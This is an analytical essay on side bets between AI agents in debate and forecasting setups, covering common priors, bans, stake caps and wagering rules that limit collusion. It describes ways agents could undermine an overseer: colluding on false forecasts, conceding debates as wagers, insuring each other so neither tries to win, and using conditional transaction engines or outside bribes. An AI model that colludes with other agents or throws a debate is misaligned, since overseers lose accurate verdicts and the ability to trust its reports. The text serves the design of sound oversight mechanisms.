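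In one example, Alice is a doctor, and each AI system aims for good treatment but also favours the drugs of the company behind it. One company's gain from a prescription is another's loss, so these biases cancel out in a weighted average of the systems' aims. Each system commits to a way of conversing, and Alice sees these commitments before deciding how to question the systems and what to do. If a perfectly aligned system could lead her to the best action, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than that, where ε is the largest gap between her aims and the weighted average.

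The proof rests on what would happen if one system switched to full disclosure. Suppose that, of two drugs X and Y, the better one for a patient is worth 0.8 and the other 0.4. Each company's system values the treatment as the doctor does, plus 0.3 if she prescribes its own drug and minus 0.3 if she prescribes the rival's. If neither system discloses the trial data, she chooses at random and the average treatment is worth 0.6. If either disclosed it, she would choose the better drug and the average would rise to 0.8. The biases cancel, so the two systems' expected payoffs would rise by 0.4 in total, and at least one system would gain 0.2 or more. That system would disclose, so silence cannot be an equilibrium.

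This calculation adds up the systems' expectations, which makes sense only if they use the same probabilities. Collina and colleagues assume a commonly known prior over what Alice knows, what the systems know and the true state of the world. Suppose instead that X's system thinks the data will favour Y for 90% of patients, and Y's system thinks they will favour X for 90%. Each then expects 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 from disclosure and 0.6 from silence, so the proof no longer rules out silence. A system could still gain by disclosing part of the data, so Alice might learn something, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that she will.

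Collina and colleagues weaken other assumptions. In one version, Alice reports her beliefs honestly and chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but doesn't always choose the best. In another, she tests all the systems and then uses only the one that serves her best. The second version needs no special conditions on how information is distributed, but it keeps the common prior.

Their experiments concern the systems' aims rather than their beliefs. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, then rate them again under up to 100 rewordings of its instructions. A weighted average of the reworded versions' ratings matched the original ratings substantially better than any single version did. They found the same with film ratings and opinion polls. The best weighted average can't do worse than the best single version, since it can put all its weight on that version, but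 the size of the improvement supports the idea that a varied group of systems can come close to a user's aims even when no member does.

Side payments would not always hurt Alice in this setting. If the company whose drug she prescribes had to pay its rival 0.3, neither system would prefer one drug over the other, and both would prefer that she see the data. The two pessimistic systems would favor this contract because each expects to receive the payment. Two optimistic systems would instead favor a contract in which the company whose drug she does not prescribe pays its rival. That contract would give each system a stronger incentive to mislead her.

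## Banning or limiting side bets

An overseer whose agents hold different priors can still try to stop them from betting on their disagreements. Forbidding payments between agents is the obvious rule, but it would miss bets made without such payments and may block some payments that help the overseer.

### What a ban would have to cover

A bet needs a stake, an event that settles it and a reason for the loser to honour it. These come from different sources in different kinds of bet, so no single restriction stops all side bets.

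| Kind of bet | What makes it possible | What the overseer can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Payment between agents | A transferable resource and a way to commit to paying | The right to transfer money, computing time or credit |
| Favours traded across debates | Memory and a good chance of meeting again | Records of earlier debates and repeated pairings |
| Bet with a third party | Communication with outsiders and something to stake | Outside contacts and spendable resources |
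| In-debate wager | An event the debaters can observe and a judge who accepts concessions | News during the debate and unchecked concessions |

An overseer that issues computing time can make it non-transferable, although an agent could still use its own time to do another agent's work. Even agents with money have trouble betting if they cannot bind themselves to pay, because the loser has no reason to. *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (Sompolinsky, Newman and colleagues, 2026) describes conditional transaction engines, which store "if this, then that" instructions and carry them out while the user is offline. Two debaters with access to such an engine could tell it to move money from the loser to the winner, so neither would have to trust the other to pay.

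To stop agents from trading favours across debates, the overseer can start each debate with fresh copies of the agents that have no memory of earlier debates. If it also rewards each debate separately, training discourages a debater from conceding a debate it could have won. Bets with third parties are harder to prevent once the verdict is public, because outsiders can always bet with each other. Outsiders can influence a debater only if they have a way to reach and reward it, which the overseer can try to block.

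Wagers made within a debate are the hardest to ban because the verdict itself is the stake. The overseer cannot forbid communication, since a debate requires it, and some wagers don't need messages. In the earlier game of closing statements, each debater only followed its own private adviser. The overseer cannot stop a debater from arguing badly, but it can cut debaters off from outside news and have the judge check the answers after a concession.

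### The case for a ban

Some side bets weaken a debater's incentive to win, which is one argument for banning them. For example, if debaters insure each other by agreeing that the winner will pay the loser half the reward, each gets the same amount either way and has no incentive to win. But debaters who bet on themselves have more reason to win, so the argument supports a narrower rule against contracts that pay a debater for losing.

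A second argument is that side payments pay for collusion. It is stronger than the first because it applies even when the agents share a prior. The two forecasters who hid their disagreement by both reporting 0.55 needed a side payment to make the deal attractive to each of them. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, point out that after such a deal the overseer may place too much confidence in the combined forecast and can no longer tell which forecasters are accurate. They also note that organisations often have forecasters deliberate in small groups before reporting. This lets the forecasters share information, but it also gives them a chance to arrange a false report.

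The third argument is that bets create no value. This is true only if the bet has no effect beyond the transfer, and even then it doesn't show that the bet does harm. If A loses some computing time to B and neither needed it for the debate, the overseer has lost nothing.

### The case against a ban

Bets reveal beliefs. If B sells A a ticket for 0.55 that pays 1 when the judge is careful, the overseer learns that A's probability is probably above 0.55 and B's below it. Bets also reward accuracy. Chen, Devanur and colleagues (2014) note in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that market prices have equalled or beaten other forecasts on subjects from politics to product launches.

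Disagreement can also encourage traders to gather information. When traders share a prior, each has little reason to pay for research, because its trades reveal part of the findings to the others. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) observes that different beliefs can offset this problem by giving traders an additional, speculative reason to investigate. But an overseer could get all these benefits by offering small bets itself, so they are not a reason to let agents pay each other.

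A more serious objection is that the overseer may be unable to enforce the ban. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the judge is careful, and A and B put the probability of that at 0.8 and 0.3. Each then expects to gain 0.25 from every ticket traded at 0.55. If the overseer detects one secret deal in ten and fines each party 5, the expected fine is 0.5, which deters deals of fewer than two tickets but not larger ones. A fixed fine therefore fails to deter the largest bets, which matter most, unless large transfers are easier to detect.

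A ban may also leave agents with only the more harmful bets. In the earlier example of the retracted study, letting the verdict depend on the retraction raised A's expected reward by 0.3 and B's by 0.2. A cash ticket on the retraction at a price of 0.50 would offer the same expected gains without affecting the verdict. If the overseer bans the ticket, the debaters can still bet through the verdict. But allowing the ticket does not fully solve the problem, because debaters who care only about expected rewards would want both bets. Allowing it helps if the debaters dislike risk and the ticket gives them as much betting as they want, or if they fear losing permission to bet.

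### Whether a bet counts as an improvement

Economists usually call a trade an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. By this standard, called Pareto dominance, a voluntary bet is an improvement because both sides expect to gain.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) argues that the Pareto standard is less convincing when people disagree about facts. In its example, Ann and Bill each have one dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. If they bet their dollars against each other, each expects to gain about 33 cents. Mathematically, this is the same as a trade between someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers bananas. But unlike a difference in tastes, Ann and Bill's disagreement means that at least one of them is mistaken.

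Their criterion, no-betting Pareto dominance, has two conditions. Everyone the trade affects must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must be a single belief under which they would all prefer it. The oil bet fails the second condition. If the probability of a high price is p, Ann gains 2p − 1 on average and Bill gains 1 − 2p, so no value of p makes both positive. A's purchase of the ticket from B fails for the same reason.

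The criterion allows people with different beliefs to share risk. Suppose Agnes has an idea for a company that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose the $1 million investment if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but cannot bear the risk. Barry puts it at only 0.3 but would invest the $1 million in return for half the profit. They would still want the deal if both used Agnes's 0.9, so its appeal does not depend on their disagreement.

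Brunnermeier and colleagues use a different criterion, which they illustrate with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Joe put the probability that it was natural at 0.9, and Bob put it at 0.1. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but together they would be $50 worse off whoever won.

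Under the belief-neutral criterion, a planner evaluates the bet using Joe's belief, Bob's belief and every weighted average of the two. If the bet is wasteful under all of them, the planner can call it inefficient without knowing who is right. The criterion does not classify bets that are wasteful under only some of these beliefs. For example, suppose Bob instead thought the pillow was probably poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society. Cutting it open would then be worthwhile under Bob's belief but not under Joe's.

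The two criteria treat a costless bet differently. When A buys the ticket from B, their combined wealth stays the same under every belief, so if they don't mind risk, the bet isn't wasteful under the belief-neutral criterion. It isn't wasteful under the no-betting criterion either, but that criterion doesn't count the trade as an improvement.

An in-debate wager is more like the pillow bet. The debaters' rewards always add up to 1, but the overseer loses a verdict on the question it asked. If an honest debate would have been informative, this is a loss under either debater's belief. A bet that makes a debater work harder can remain unclassified. Suppose it leads A to check a source, which takes effort valued at 0.4, and the check is worth 1 to the overseer only if the judge is careful. The check's expected net value is then 0.4 under A's belief of 0.8 that the judge is careful, but -0.1 under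 B's belief of 0.3.

Both criteria can mislead an overseer that doesn't count itself among the affected parties. Suppose two risk-averse debaters agree that each has a 50% chance of winning, and they insure each other so that each receives half the reward whatever the verdict. This agreement passes the no-betting test because it is risk sharing, even though neither debater now has a reason to win. It fails the test if the overseer is counted, because the overseer is worse off under any belief that makes an honest contest valuable.

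Gilboa and colleagues do not share the view that adults should be as free to act on their beliefs as on their tastes. They consider it especially weak for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. An AI debater that stakes computing time supplied by its overseer is in a similar position, so respect for its beliefs is a poor reason to let it bet.

Gilboa and colleagues suggest that a regulator could ask the parties to a large financial deal to present one belief under which neither would lose. An overseer could demand the same before approving a contract between agents. The overseer would not need to measure the agents' real beliefs, because no single belief would justify a pure bet. This would work only for contracts the agents disclose. The test also suits agents with definite probabilities better than agents without them. Gilboa and Samuelson later argue in *No-betting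 Pareto under ambiguity* that the definition behind the test may be too narrow for agents who are not Bayesian.

### Separating earned revenue from betting revenue

The same problem arises when a designer judges a mechanism by its revenue. Sompolinsky and colleagues study a conditional transaction mechanism that decides which stored instructions to check first and which one to carry out. The order matters because each check causes a delay.

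In one example, instruction A is worth 10 if its condition holds, and instruction B is worth 6 if its condition holds. The most optimistic agents put the chances at 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, and each check reduces the value of whatever comes later by 10%. The mechanism checks A first because, on these reports, that order is worth 7.16 and the reverse order is worth 5.7. The most optimistic agent for each instruction pays its expected contribution in advance, which is 5 for A and 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 6 = 2.16 for B, and the mechanism keeps the total of 7.16 whatever happens.

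Sompolinsky and colleagues want to assess such a mechanism by comparing its revenue with the most that any mechanism could earn. Without a common prior, that maximum is infinite, as it is for an overseer that sells tickets. Suppose agent 1 thinks condition A will hold with probability 0.75 and condition B with probability 0.25, while agent 2 believes the reverse. Each pays the mechanism 13 in advance. If A holds, agent 2 pays 20 to agent 1. If A fails and B holds, agent 1 pays 64 to agent 2, but this payment is worth only 32 because of the delay. Agent 1 expects to receive 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 32 = 13 from these transfers, and agent 2 expects 0.75 × 0.75 × 32 − 0.25 × 20 = 13. Both are therefore willing to take part, and the mechanism keeps 26 without having carried out a useful instruction for anyone. If all the payments were a thousand times larger, it would keep 26,000.

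Their solution, no-betting revenue, counts an outcome only if it meets three conditions:

- The mechanism's revenue is the same whatever happens.
- Each agent is willing to take part under its own belief.
- Revenue does not exceed the total value that the allocation would produce on average under some belief within the range of the agents' beliefs.

Payments between agents cancel out in that total. In the example the total is zero, so the benchmark excludes the revenue of 26. If the mechanism instead carried out an instruction worth 10, and the agents' probabilities for its condition ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, the benchmark would allow revenue of up to 8.

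Sompolinsky and colleagues took the idea from Gilboa and colleagues but changed the criterion. The original requires every affected agent to gain strictly, but competition can force agents to pay everything a trade is worth to them, so it would reject an ordinary competitive sale. Sompolinsky and colleagues therefore count the auctioneer as a participant and allow the agents to just break even.

The original criterion also accepts any belief as justification, even one that assigns positive probability to events every agent considers impossible, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. A trade can pass their test if someone adds an imaginary state in which it brings everyone eternal bliss. In a revenue benchmark, such a state could justify payments of any size, so Sompolinsky and colleagues limit the beliefs to the range of the agents' own beliefs.

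For a sequence of checks, they allow a different belief at each step. Suppose two agents think A will hold with probability 0.5 and B never will, while two others think A never will and B will with probability 0.1. Each instruction is worth 1. One of the first pair pays 0.5 for A. One of the second pair pays 0.09 for B, because it is sure that A will fail and the mechanism will reach B. No agent has paid more than it thinks its instruction is worth, but no single belief within the agents' range supports more than 0.545 of the total 0.59.

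Forbidding advance payments to agents would not have been enough, because agents can recreate the same bet through later payments to each other while all advance payments go to the mechanism. The mechanism's revenue can then again grow without limit. An overseer that bans one form of payment faces the same problem.

Sompolinsky and colleagues prove that, with enough competition for each instruction, certain equilibria of their mechanisms earn at least a fixed fraction of the benchmark, however many instructions there are. It is not known whether those equilibria always exist. The benchmark also limits only the revenue that counts, so a mechanism that meets it may still contain bets.

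### Capping the stakes

An overseer that cannot stop bets might limit their size. Eliaz and Spiegler showed that agents who foresee manipulation already keep their stakes no larger than the cost of manipulation. A cap protects the overseer from agents who do not foresee manipulation and from outsiders who would pay for a particular result.

In the earlier example where honesty was best before both judges, the smaller margin over deception was 0.1. Honesty therefore remains best before both if the amount by which side payments can favour deception is capped at 0.09. The cap must apply to the total across all the debater's contracts, since ten contracts that each favour deception by 0.05 would together favour it by 0.5.

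The overseer gives up little by setting such a cap, but it has to know the smaller margin to set it. If deception already wins with some judges, no cap will make honesty the best strategy with those judges. A cap also doesn't prevent a debater with mistaken beliefs from losing a little in each of many debates.

Sports leagues ban betting by participants, who can change the result. In November 2025, baseball's betting partners also capped wagers on single pitches, which are easy targets because the pitcher largely controls them and one bad pitch rarely decides a game. The cap limits how much an outsider can win, and therefore how large a bribe they could profitably offer a player. Bettors can weaken this limit by acting together. If each can win at most $500, one bettor could not profitably offer the pitcher more than that, but twenty together could offer up to $10,000.

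The comparison with AI agents fails in several ways. A league knows who its players are, whereas a developer may run thousands of copies of one model. Betting companies can keep records of their customers' wagers, but a wager that debaters settle by conceding leaves no such record. Players who break the rules risk their careers, a deterrent that doesn't apply to a copy that exists for only one debate. Unlike a league, however, an overseer can read the agents' messages, erase their memories and rerun the same debate to see whether an irrelevant event changes who wins.

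### Raising the reward for winning

A side bet of fixed size matters less when the reward is larger. If the overseer raises the reward from 1 to 10, the insurance payment that removes a debater's interest in winning rises from 1/2 to 5. The smaller margin in favour of honesty rises from 0.1 to 1, so the overseer could tolerate larger side payments.

In-debate wagers become more tempting, however, because debaters stake the reward itself. The expected gains from the wager on the retracted study rise from 0.3 and 0.2 to 3 and 2, so a penalty that deterred the debaters before may no longer do so. Side bets may grow too if debaters can spend their rewards on them. A debater that expects deception to win also has more reason to deceive.

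### Payment rules that leave no certain profit

An overseer could instead require agents to bet through a rule it controls. The wagering mechanisms Chen and colleagues examined resemble the earlier rule that pays each forecaster its score minus the group's average, except that agents put up stakes and larger stakes count for more. Chen and colleagues assume that agents do not change their beliefs when they see what others think. One of their examples is an online advertising exchange, where companies' algorithms would bet within milliseconds on whether a user will respond to an advertisement.

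Each agent does best by reporting its true belief, but an agent who knows that the others disagree can make a guaranteed profit. Suppose A reports 0.8, B reports 0.3 and C reports 0.55, and each stakes 1. Under the quadratic score, C gains about 0.042 whatever the outcome. Any report between about 0.49 and 0.60 would protect C from a loss.

Chen and colleagues remove this opportunity by comparing each agent's score with the score of a combined forecast made from the other agents' reports. If the combined forecast is a simple average, C is compared with a forecast of 0.55, so C gains nothing by reporting 0.55. The overseer now keeps 0.0625 from the three agents whatever happens, and an agent acting alone still does best by reporting honestly.

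The rule gives up normality, the property that an agent expects to earn less when a rival's report moves to what the agent believes is the truth. Suppose three agents report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 with equal stakes. The second agent expects to gain nothing, because the other two reports average 0.4. If the first agent comes to agree with the second and also reports 0.4, the average of the other two rises to 0.55, and the second agent now expects a profit.

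The rule also does not stop agents from colluding. In the example with A, B and C, A and B together lose 0.0625 whatever happens if they report honestly. If both report 0.55 instead, they lose nothing, and the overseer's profit disappears.

Freeman and colleagues designed a rule to prevent this kind of collusion. Let D be the sum of all n reports minus n/2. If agent i reports r, it receives:

D^k + k(x − r)D^(k−1)

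Here x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and k is an even number. A group's total payment depends only on the sum of its own reports and the sum of everyone else's. If A and B change their reports from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.55 each, their sum stays at 1.1 and they gain nothing. Raising the sum earns them more if the event happens but less if it does not, and lowering it does the opposite, so they cannot gain in both cases.

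This result holds if every report stays between ε and 1 − ε and k is greater than (n + 2)/(2ε). For two agents whose reports stay between 0.1 and 0.9, k must be at least 22. In the example D is 0.1, so the difference between A's payments in the two outcomes is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. If the overseer scaled up all payments to make this difference one dollar, two agents who both reported 0.85 would each have more than 10¹⁷ dollars at stake. Freeman and colleagues recognise this drawback and leave open how to design a rule that has reasonable incentives and affordable payments.

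They also propose rules that prevent such collusion for all reports but give agents less reason to be precise. One rule pays an agent a dollar if it gave the actual outcome a probability above 0.5. An agent that believes the probability is 0.8 earns the same by reporting 0.6 as by telling the truth. Freeman and colleagues improve this rule by combining it with one that pays every agent the score of the median report. Honesty is then always at least as good as any other report, and every false report is worse than honesty for some combination of the others' reports. But an agent that is sure its report will not affect the median still has little reason to be exact.

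The rules in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* reward honest reporting and prevent agents from making a guaranteed profit by colluding. But A and B would still disagree, so they could report honestly and also bet on the verdict elsewhere.

### Leaving no side bet worth making

An overseer might design a betting rule that leaves agents wanting no further bets. One candidate is the parimutuel consensus mechanism, in which a proxy stakes each agent's money as well as possible given the agent's reported belief and everyone else's bets. Freeman and Pennock report in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* that the mechanism is Pareto optimal and its payments balance, but it is not incentive compatible.

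Suppose A thinks an event has probability 0.8, B thinks it has probability 0.3, and each has 1 to stake. If both report honestly, the proxy stakes all of A's money on the event and all of B's against it, at a price of 0.50. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. If A instead reports 0.45, the price falls to 0.45, and the proxy stakes 0.9 of A's money on the event and 0.1 against it. A still gains 1 if the event happens but loses only about 0.82 if it does not. A does better by reporting a lower probability than it believes, and the overseer learns less about A's actual belief.

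No rule without random payments can have all four of these properties: it leaves no profitable side bet, makes honesty optimal, avoids a loss for the overseer, and gives every agent a reason to take part. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, by Chen, Liu and Wang, shows that rules using lotteries can combine them. However, agents that dislike risk may find the lotteries unattractive, and such a rule covers only the resources agents stake in it. Debaters could still use the verdict as the stake in a side bet by agreeing that the loser of the bet will concede the debate.
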